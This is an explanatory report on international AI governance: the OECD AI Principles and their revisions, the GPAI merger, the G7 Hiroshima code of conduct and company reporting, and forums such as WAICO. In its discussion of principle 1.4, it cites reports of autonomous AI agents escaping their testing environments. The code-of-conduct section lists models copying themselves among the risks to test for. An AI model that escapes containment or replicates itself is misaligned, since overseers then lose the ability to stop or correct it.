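# International AI governance forums: the OECD AI Principles, the Bletchley summits and the United Nations

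## What the forums are and the terms needed to compare them

International AI governance is the work that governments do together on artificial intelligence. They agree on principles, compare national rules, commission scientific assessments and, in a few cases, write treaties. No single body runs this work. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed on together, and its core is the OECD AI Principles. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Since 2019, the G7 group of advanced economies, the United Nations and the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union) have also produced AI texts, as has a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In July 2026, China and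 a group of other states founded an organisation in Shanghai.

Most international work on AI governance is recent. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) traces the G7's first work on AI to a ministers' meeting under Japan's presidency in 2016. The OECD began its own work the same year. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate, AI came up only twice in 2017 but in about 39 speeches in 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably explains much of the rise.

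### Why governments talk about AI across borders

A company can train an AI model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell it in a hundred more, so a government that regulates alone reaches only part of what affects its citizens. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, add a commercial reason for governments to cooperate. If they handle risks in compatible ways, a developer can build for a world market. The paper also points to dangers that cross borders, such as the possibility that protein-folding models that help chemists find drugs could help someone else develop a bioweapon.

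Poorer countries have a different reason to attend. Governments with no leading developers at home mostly want access to models, computing power and training, much of which has to come from abroad. Very few countries can build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and investment is just as concentrated. One estimate cited by Kerry and colleagues puts total AI investment at $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany together.

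These motives call for different partners, which partly explains why several bodies work on AI at once. Some of the overlap arose without a plan, as existing organisations added AI to their work. The OECD approached it as economic policy, the Council of Europe as a human rights issue, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as an ethical one. Governments also set up new forums with different participants. China and India, which belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD, both backed the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit.

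Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded allies to manage the deepest cooperation, because a wider group has less common ground. Rivalry also increases the number of forums. In 2024 the United States and China each promoted an AI resolution in the General Assembly. Each supported the other's, but the resolutions led to two separate "groups of friends". By Natorski's figures, the United States and Morocco lead one of around 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead one of around 80. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, borrow the term "competitive regime creation" for dissatisfied states building new institutions to contest the rules of the old ones, and they interpret the Shanghai organisation as an example.

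*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to sort AI policy instruments into layers, from the most abstract to the most concrete. The scheme had eight layers in 2020 and 15 by 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for a central regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Kerry and colleagues reject the idea as premature.

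### Clubs and universal forums

A *club forum* is a body or meeting that chooses or invites its members, whether by shared values, wealth, AI capability or region. The G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summits are club forums. A *universal forum*, such as the General Assembly or UNESCO, is one that every UN member state may take part in.

A club need not be rich or Western. The African Union, which has had a continental AI strategy since 2024, is a club because only African states can join. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI institutions and texts by how they admit members. They distinguish several membership criteria: values for the G7, capability for the OECD, and geography for the African Union, the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

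Some clubs restrict who drafts an agreement but let other states join it afterwards, and scholars classify these clubs differently. Natorski lists the OECD Recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and the Council of Europe's treaty under "open membership", because states outside those bodies can sign up. Guey and colleagues treat all three as gated. They disagree more about which stage matters than about the facts. A country that joins late accepts wording that others settled, so signing is worth less than taking part in the drafting. All three bodies are clubs under the definition above, which depends on who holds the seats.

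The Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is harder to classify. Guey and colleagues coded it as open to any sovereign state, with no test of values, but they based this on China's proposal a month before WAICO was founded. China's foreign ministry says it welcomes more members. For now, WAICO looks universal in its stated design, but its members make up about a fifth of the world's states.

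Talks between two governments fall outside both types, but they can still be important. Kerry and colleagues think no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China first agree with each other.

### Treaties, soft law and declarations

A *treaty* is an agreement that legally binds the states that consent to it. A state usually consents by signing the agreement and then ratifying it, which means confirming its acceptance through its own procedures. WAICO's founding agreement is going through both steps. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records a further signing on 31 July, with representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam.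 In *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

Treaties do not always impose heavy duties. A treaty that founds an organisation, for example, may require little of its members beyond membership.

*Soft law* is agreed text that states expectations and has no legal force, though those who agreed to it may still feel pressure to comply. The OECD has produced around 460 legal instruments since 1961 and classifies them by their force. Its Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, and its international agreements bind the parties. The AI Principles are soft law because they are a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best"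 to carry it out. An *adherent* is a state, or the EU, that has formally accepted the Principles, whether or not it belongs to the OECD.

A *declaration* is a kind of soft law: a statement that governments issue together in their own names, usually at the end of a meeting. Declarations tend to contain general principles and long-term goals, and even their political commitments apply only to the governments that sign them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, more than 60 countries endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

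Soft law can later become binding in a country when its legislature copies a phrase from a Recommendation into a statute. The OECD names the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN among those that use its definition of an AI system in their laws, regulations or guidance.

### The regime complex

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term *regime complex* for "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". AI diplomacy now has this kind of overlap. A small-scale example would be three blocks of flats that share a courtyard but have separate house rules and no common landlord.

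Their example was the ownership of seeds and plant genes. A 1961 convention protects the rights of plant breeders. The World Trade Organization sets minimum standards for patents and other intellectual property. The Convention on Biological Diversity promotes sharing the profits from genetic resources. Two other bodies deal with farming and seed collections. The five have different members and timetables, and they have no agreed rule for which one prevails when they conflict.

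Raustiala and Victor expected four consequences. Existing rules would shape and limit new ones. Governments would use whichever forum suited them best, which scholars call forum shopping. Rules would contradict one another where institutions overlap. And negotiators, unable to make all the rules consistent, would choose broad wording and leave the details to those who implement the rules.

Guey and colleagues call the regime complex the standard way of describing AI governance. The definition fits, but AI forums have mostly produced soft law, while the plant case consists largely of treaties, where a state that obeys one may breach another. A government given two conflicting AI recommendations can follow either, or neither, without breaking any law. Contradictions therefore do less harm than they would among treaties, though forum shopping is probably easier when joining is so easy.

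### Three questions for every forum

Although these bodies are very different, they can be compared by who may join, what they cover, and what obliges anyone to act.

*Who may join* takes in both the seat and the signature, for the reasons above.

*What is covered* depends partly on scope. The OECD Principles apply to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, so they cover a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot. The British government focused the Bletchley summit on the most advanced models. Coverage also depends on priorities, which Guey and colleagues measure roughly by scoring how much weight each text gives to various principles. They add up the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtract those for rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the UN's new AI bodies 0 and WAICO,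 as proposed, +2. In their sample, the bodies that screen members by shared values also lean towards rights and safety. Part of that pattern may come from the measure itself, since openness raises the score, and the sample is only fifteen hand-picked cases.

*What obliges anyone to act* covers a text's legal form, whom it addresses and whether anyone checks that it is followed. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made a voluntary pledge separate from the two declarations by leaders and ministers. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI and accepted that jurisdictions might apply it differently. The OECD Recommendation is no more binding than these, but it instructs a committee to report on how adherents are carrying it out.

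The table lists the main multilateral forums by the year each began. The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models, grew out of the Bletchley series and count as part of it.

| Forum | Year it began | Who belongs | Legal form of main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | 38 OECD members, plus non-members that adhere | Recommendation, not binding |
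| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 2020 | 46 countries and the EU | Declaration, not binding |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | All UNESCO member states | Recommendation, not binding |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | G7 members; a wider Friends Group has 54 states and the EU | Guiding principles and code of conduct, not binding |
| Bletchley series of summits | 2023 | Governments that the host invites | Declarations, not binding |
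| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, with the Global Digital Compact | 2024 | All UN member states | Resolutions, not binding |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | States that join; open beyond Europe | Treaty, binding on its parties |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | 2025 | 40 experts on the Panel; all UN member states in the Dialogue | Resolution, not binding |
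| WAICO | 2025 (proposed), 2026 (founded) | 38 founding member states | Treaty that sets up the organisation |

The information on the Friends Group comes from Natorski, and the figure for its size is from 2025. GPAI began as a separate partnership and joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. According to the OECD, GPAI reached its present size in February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* counts the EU in addition to the 46 countries.

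The number of adherents to the OECD Principles is less certain. The OECD's overview of the Principles gives 47, but Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the organisation, which makes 48 with the 38 members. Most likely, the overview is out of date.

There are two common complaints about the clubs. One is that they leave out most countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres made this point at WAICO's launch, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI. The other is that their agenda is too technical, with much about testing models and managing risks and too little about jobs, inequality and who holds power over the technology.

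## The OECD AI Principles

The Recommendation that contains the Principles has an operative text of about five pages. It began with an expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee drafted the Recommendation from the group's paper, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 42 countries accepted it at the outset, including some outside the OECD.

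The text has two sections. Section 1 contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, and Section 2 gives governments five recommendations for their own policies. The OECD calls all ten the "OECD AI Principles".

### What the text covers

The main requirement in the definition of an AI system is that the system "infers" from its input how to produce its outputs. A spam filter that learned from examples meets the definition, but a payroll program that only applies formulas its programmers wrote probably does not. The definition does not depend on a model's size or cost, so the same ten points apply to frontier AI and to a small shop's stock-forecasting tool.

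Section 1 is mainly for *AI actors*, meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, from design and data collection to testing, use and retirement. A hospital that runs a diagnostic tool and the company that trained the tool are both AI actors. The patients are *stakeholders*, a wider group that includes anyone the system affects.

| Principle | What AI actors (1.1–1.5) or governments (2.1–2.5) should do | Main change in 2024 |
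|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting nature | Explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Respect rights, privacy, fairness and labour rights at every stage, and keep humans able to oversee the system | New text on disinformation and misuse; "privacy" in the heading |
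| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Make people aware when they are dealing with AI, help them understand its outputs, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge them | More to disclose: capabilities, limitations and sources of data |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Make systems work safely in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | New clauses on overriding harmful systems and on the integrity of information |
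| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for a system's proper functioning, keep traceable records and manage risks throughout its life | Traceability and risk management, formerly in 1.4; intellectual property and labour rights among the risks |
| 2.1 Research and development | Invest in long-term research and open datasets, and encourage companies to do the same | Open science and open-source tools |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI ecosystem | Develop data, computing power and networks, widen access to them, and support safe ways of sharing data | A fuller list of what the ecosystem includes |
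| 2.3 Policy environment | Let developers try out systems under controlled conditions, and adapt existing rules to AI where needed | Co-operation between jurisdictions so that their rules work together |
| 2.4 Skills and jobs | Teach people to use AI, help workers whom it displaces, and aim to share the benefits fairly | Social protection for displaced workers; quality of public services |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Work with other governments, including those of developing countries, on knowledge, technical standards and comparable statistics | Minor wording |

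Most of the ten provisions are loosely worded. AI actors should provide information "appropriate to the context", and governments should adapt their rules "as appropriate", with no indication of who judges what is appropriate. More detailed texts may follow on some points. The *Annual Update on OECD Standard-Setting* (OECD, 2025) lists a separate Recommendation on AI in the labour market among the instruments OECD committees were drafting.

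### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD Council changed only the definition of an AI system. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that chatbots and image generators count. The new definition also covers systems with implicit objectives, input from machines as well as people, and systems that keep changing after their release.

The revision of May 2024 was much broader, and its most important addition for advanced AI is in principle 1.4. Mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) suggested that the Principles should reflect the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, which participants in the Bletchley Park summit had discussed. The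 OECD added the clause six months after the summit, which is a fairly clear case of one club forum influencing another.

The OECD's summary of the revision describes people stepping in to override or shut down such systems, but the clause itself does not mention people. Human oversight appears in principle 1.2 instead.

The 2019 version of principle 1.4 also made AI actors responsible for keeping systems traceable and managing risk at every stage. Both duties are now in principle 1.5, because they matter for every principle and not only for safety. As a side effect, principle 1.4 now states that systems "should be robust" and mechanisms "should be in place" without identifying who is responsible. The opening of Section 1 partly fills this gap by calling on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles".

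In 2019, Principle 1.3 called for plain-language information about how a system reached its result, for people who had been harmed by the result and wanted to challenge it. The principle now covers everyone the system affects, but it is weaker because it calls for this information only "where feasible and useful".

### What adherence means

Adherents promise only to make their best efforts to follow the Principles. They do not have to ratify the text in parliament or change their national laws. The OECD Council invites all other governments to adhere.

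The main check on adherents is a report to the Council on how they are carrying out the Recommendation. The next is due within five years of the 2024 revision, so by May 2029. After that, reports are required only every ten years, which is a long interval given that the OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system after four years.

Ten of the 48 adherents are not OECD members. Eight of them had adhered by the end of 2023. The EU had also adhered by the time of the 2024 revision, which the OECD (2024) announced in *OECD updates AI Principles to stay abreast of rapid technological developments*. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025.

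| Group | Adherents |
|---|---|
| OECD members in the EU (22) | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| OECD members outside the EU (16) | Australia, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States |
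| Other states (9) | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ukraine |
| Regional organisation (1) | European Union |

Adherence does not seem to be good evidence that countries share a political outlook. Under principle 1.2, AI actors should respect democratic values, yet the adherents include Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. This may not be a contradiction, since the principle could be read as covering how people build and use AI, not how a country chooses its rulers.

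### Committees, data and guidance

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee is responsible for the Recommendation and leaves most of the work to its Working Party on AI Governance, which dates from 2022. Government delegates there share experience, develop practical guidance and prepare the reports to the Council.

The main source of information on the OECD AI Principles is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that the OECD launched in February 2020. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to enter its new AI policies in the site's database, along with details such as budgets and target groups. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

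*The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) presented a newer tool on 19 February 2026 for measuring countries' AI capabilities and their progress with the Recommendation. According to the foreword, the index combines 28 indicators. Statisticians estimate missing values, convert the indicators to a common scale, then weight and combine them. As with any composite score, the result depends partly on the weights.

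The Index is based on the five recommendations to governments in Section 2, so it does not measure whether AI actors follow the safety or transparency principles in Section 1. It also compares only OECD members, which leaves out adherents such as Brazil and Singapore.

On the same day, the OECD published guidance for companies on due diligence, which means looking for the harm their business might cause and acting to prevent or reduce it. Adherents had asked for such guidance in the 2024 implementation report, where some complained that the Principles were too general to apply. In an advisory before the release, the OECD (2026) said the guidance should help companies deal with adverse impacts and so support investment and growth.

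AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that the guidance is not binding but has the backing of every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU. It is for multinational companies in every sector, whether they supply inputs for AI, develop models or build AI into their products. Companies can use it to apply both the AI Principles and the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. This link could matter because governments that adhere to the Guidelines must run National Contact Points, which hear complaints about companies and offer mediation but cannot impose penalties.

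### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India, Japan, the United States and the EU. The OECD hosted GPAI from the beginning, but GPAI's membership was separate until the merger of July 2024. The OECD counted 44 countries in the new partnership, consisting of its own members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

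All member countries have equal standing in GPAI, including those outside the OECD, such as India. Ministers meet in a Council that sets the general direction. A Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme and admit new members. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions. More than 500 experts contribute to the research.

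To join, the OECD requires a new member to adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate qualified experts. New members also pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide on applications by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant.

This makes adherence useful as the way into a body where governments plan joint work. Saudi Arabia joined GPAI eight months after adhering. The lists of adherents and GPAI members still differ. India, Senegal and Serbia were already in GPAI at the merger and do not appear among the adherents in the OECD's 2024 report. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine adhere to the Principles but are not in GPAI.

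### How much influence the Principles have had

The first sign of the principles' influence came within weeks, when leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Osaka in June 2019 and welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, none of which is in the table of adherents above, so the wording reached governments that had no part in adopting it at the OECD. Their welcome does not show that the principles affected what they did afterwards, and rivals can agree more easily on general wording.

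JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, lists the G7's Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct among the initiatives that the OECD AI Principles contributed to.

The strongest evidence of the OECD's influence is that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention contain its revised definition of an AI system. The direction of influence is a little uncertain, because EU lawmakers were still negotiating their act when the OECD revised its wording, and most EU countries are also OECD members. Shared wording helps a company work out whether a product counts as AI in several places at once, but the duties that follow differ in each. The EU's act imposes binding obligations and fines, which the OECD Principles do not.

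Evidence that the Principles changed national policy is weaker. The 2024 implementation report notes that only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one and three more were preparing one. But AI became commercially important and ChatGPT appeared during the same period, so many governments would have written a strategy anyway.

Governments that had not adhered to the Principles were also making AI policy, but they reported fewer initiatives each in the database. The adherents and the EU reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives, or about 18 each, while the other 23 jurisdictions reported 170, or about seven each. The comparison is rough because adherents are on average much richer and have more officials to write policies and report them.

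Most initiatives in the database can probably be shown only to be consistent with the OECD AI Principles, not to have resulted from them. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* is therefore too generous in saying that more than 1,000 of them "follow the OECD AI Principles". The implementation report's examples for the transparency principle include a French law on algorithms in government and the EU's data protection regulation. Both are consistent with the Principles, but they date from 2016, three years before the Principles.

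Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the Principles, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector. These reports are better evidence of influence than counts of policies, because they at least link the national texts to the OECD one. However, the governments were reporting to the OECD, whose work they help to direct.

The report's survey of adherents provides limited evidence. Most respondents saw benefits from adhering, while some had trouble turning broad values into practical measures or lacked the money and expertise to do so. But only seventeen respondents answered the question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about risks. The report concludes for one principle after another that evidence "indicates progress", but the OECD was assessing its own standard.

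A better test would compare adherents with similar countries that stayed out, but this is difficult because nearly every wealthy democracy adheres. On the available evidence, the Principles have given lawmakers and officials a shared vocabulary and have probably saved some of them drafting time. There is much less reason to think that the Principles made governments adopt policies they would otherwise have rejected.

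### Principle 1.4 in practice

If a company in an adherent country sells hospitals an AI agent for ordering medicines, under principle 1.4 the agent should work safely in normal use, during foreseeable misuse by staff, and in adverse conditions such as a network failure or a cyberattack. The company would therefore test all three before the sale. It would also build in ways to let pharmacists stop an order, to correct the agent's behaviour, and to retire the agent without leaving the pharmacy unable to order anything.

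Under Principle 1.5, the company would also keep records of the agent's data and decisions, so that someone could later find out why it ordered ten times the usual dose. The company would review the risks at each stage and work with its suppliers and the hospital to reduce them. The hospital has duties as well, because it operates the agent.

The override clause has become more topical since 2024. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post from December 2026, refers to recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. An off switch that works only while an agent remains in its intended environment would hardly meet the aim of principle 1.4, though the text contains no technical test for this.

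The government's part is to "promote and implement" the principle, and it can choose how. Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Austria, Germany, Japan and others have passed laws on self-driving cars. Mexico wrote a guide for its federal administration. The OECD counts all of these as implementation, although a company can ignore a guide more easily than a statute. The government would then enter its measure in the OECD.AI database.

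If the government does nothing, it breaks no law and faces no penalty from the OECD. Its entry in the database stays empty. The Index would not directly measure the omission, because it is structured around the recommendations in Section 2. The report due by 2029 might mention a lack of progress, but the 2024 report mostly gave examples of governments that had acted and did not name those that had fallen short. Other governments could raise the matter in the Working Party, and embarrassment among colleagues is probably the strongest pressure available.

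If the company does nothing, the OECD cannot fine it or take the agent off the market. A hospital or patient group could complain to a National Contact Point under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises if the company is a multinational, but it could expect at most mediation and a public statement. Anything stronger has to come from national law. If the agent's orders harmed a patient, the outcome would depend on the country's rules on medical products and liability. A court might at most use the Principles to help judge what a careful company would have done.

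## The G7 Hiroshima process and its company reports

Under the OECD AI Principles, governments report on their own policies, but companies are not required to report on what they do. The G7 began to fill that gap at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when it launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part.

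The G7's digital ministers had adopted two main texts by December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct is more detailed and is mainly for developers. A company, university or public body can endorse the code in its own name.

### The code of conduct

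The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", so it has a much narrower target than the OECD Principles. It is voluntary and partly a stopgap for developers to follow while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Its 11 actions fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Actions | What developers should do |
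|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risks | 1, 2 | Test systems before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own staff; watch for weaknesses and misuse once people are using the system |
| Openness | 3, 4, 5 | Publish the capabilities, limits and test results of each major system; share information about incidents; disclose how they manage risk |
| Security | 6 | Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), servers and data against hackers and insiders |
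| Content and data | 7, 11 | Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks; manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Research and public benefit | 8, 9, 10 | Invest in safety research; build systems that help with problems such as climate change and health; contribute to technical standards |

The first action lists risks that developers should test for, and the list is far more specific than anything in the OECD Principles. It includes models that help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers bias, disinformation and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

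The code is much vaguer about what developers should do when a test goes badly. They should not release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code sets no threshold for "substantial" and gives no one the job of judging whether a system meets it. Two companies could both follow the code in good faith while one releases a model that the other would have held back. The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit deal with such thresholds more directly.

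### The Friends Group

In May 2024 the process opened to other governments through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 member countries and the EU in January 2026. By August, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed 69 countries and the EU. The 69 include all 38 OECD members and 31 other countries, such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are not members. Brazil sent an observer to the group's meeting in March 2026 but has not joined.

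Belonging to the group does not seem to mean choosing a side, since Brunei and Viet Nam are members and also took part in signing WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026.

Members support "the spirit" of the process, which commits them to very little, and get meetings and training in return. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed an action plan for the year that includes workshops on the reporting framework, seminars on AI governance, and courses by the World Bank and the Japanese ministry on skills, infrastructure and small or multilingual AI systems. Everything in the plan is voluntary, and some of it was already under way. For instance, the entry for Autodesk, a software company, mostly lists things the company has already done.

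Thirty-four of the 66 members attended the meeting where the plan was agreed, and nine countries sent ministers, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The next meeting is in Tokyo in February 2027. Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners Community, which had 55 members in November 2026 and encourages developers to file reports.

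### How an organisation files a report

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. In March 2024 G7 ministers meeting in Trento took this up, and the OECD then designed a questionnaire and tried it out that summer. The Hiroshima reporting framework opened in February 2025. Under the OECD's rules, filing works like this:

1. The organisation makes sure that it is eligible. It must have its base in an OECD member country, a GPAI member country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles.
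2. It answers every question. The first version had 39, under seven themes: identifying and evaluating risk; managing risk and information security; transparency about advanced systems; governance and incidents; marking AI-generated content; safety research and investment; and wider human and global interests.
3. It attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, checks that the filer is eligible, that no question is blank and that the links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers, though it may request supporting information that stays private.
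5. The OECD publishes the full report under the filer's name and lists the filer under the "HAIP Brand". The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.
6. The organisation files again within twelve months to keep its place on the list.

Suppose a developer writes that it red-teams every major release, meaning that testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and links to a policy document. The Secretariat would check that the link opens, but not whether the red-teaming took place, how long it lasted or what the testers found.

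The only penalty is removal from the list. The OECD may delist an organisation that misses its annual report, ignores a request for more information, gives false answers or acts against what it reported. The last two grounds could be the most useful, but the Secretariat does not look for such cases. A journalist, regulator or former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

### Who has filed

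Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, and demonstrated it on 2 June. Another 31 reports followed between June and September, and the OECD published four more in November, from small organisations in France, Japan, Korea and the United States.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports filed June–September 2026 |
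|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, which probably explains much of the rise in French reports from zero to nine. Japan launched the process, and the most first-round reports came from there. Companies therefore seem to file when their own government promotes the framework. No report has come from Italy or the United Kingdom, although both are in the G7.

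Few of the filers build frontier AI. The 2026 filers include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, the advertising company Criteo, the legal research service Jus Mundi, several telecoms companies and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD applies its broad definition of an AI system here too, so almost any organisation that develops or uses AI can report on how it follows the code.

Among leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere filed reports in 2026. Google filed in 2025 and very probably again in 2026. By the end of November 2026, Amazon had not filed since its only report, in October 2025, and Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had never filed. According to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), Meta and Mistral were among the 17 organisations that helped to shape the framework. Chinese developers are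 not eligible because China meets none of the three conditions.

Pledges are a poor guide to what companies will do. When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it, including Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank. Only about 20 of them had filed reports by the end of November. More may follow, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

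### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round of reports that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. They used adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming, and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves.

The 2026 reports include more about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post from December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 described how they manage those risks over an agent's life.

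Only eight organizations assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other software it connects to. This is a significant gap because a model's surroundings affect how much damage it can do. A mistake by a model that drafts emails for a clerk to read is fairly harmless, but the same model could do much more harm with access to the company's bank account. Organization size does not fully explain the gap, since one of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees.

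These figures are counts of what organisations wrote about themselves. Their reports may leave out good practices or describe ones that they rarely follow.

### The Brookings evaluation

The most thorough outside assessment of the first round is by Bogen and colleagues, for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, both in Washington. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked for developers and deployers, or belonged to civil society groups. Their evaluation is fairly critical, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication.

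Its main criticism was that the reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mostly as developers, six mostly as deployers, and the rest fell in between. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can change or delete.

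The length of a report was not a reliable sign of the company's importance. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Microsoft's report has 60 pages and Anthropic's has 10, about as many as a tiny German consultancy's. Some of the companies under the heaviest public scrutiny gave less detailed answers and pointed to documents they had already published.

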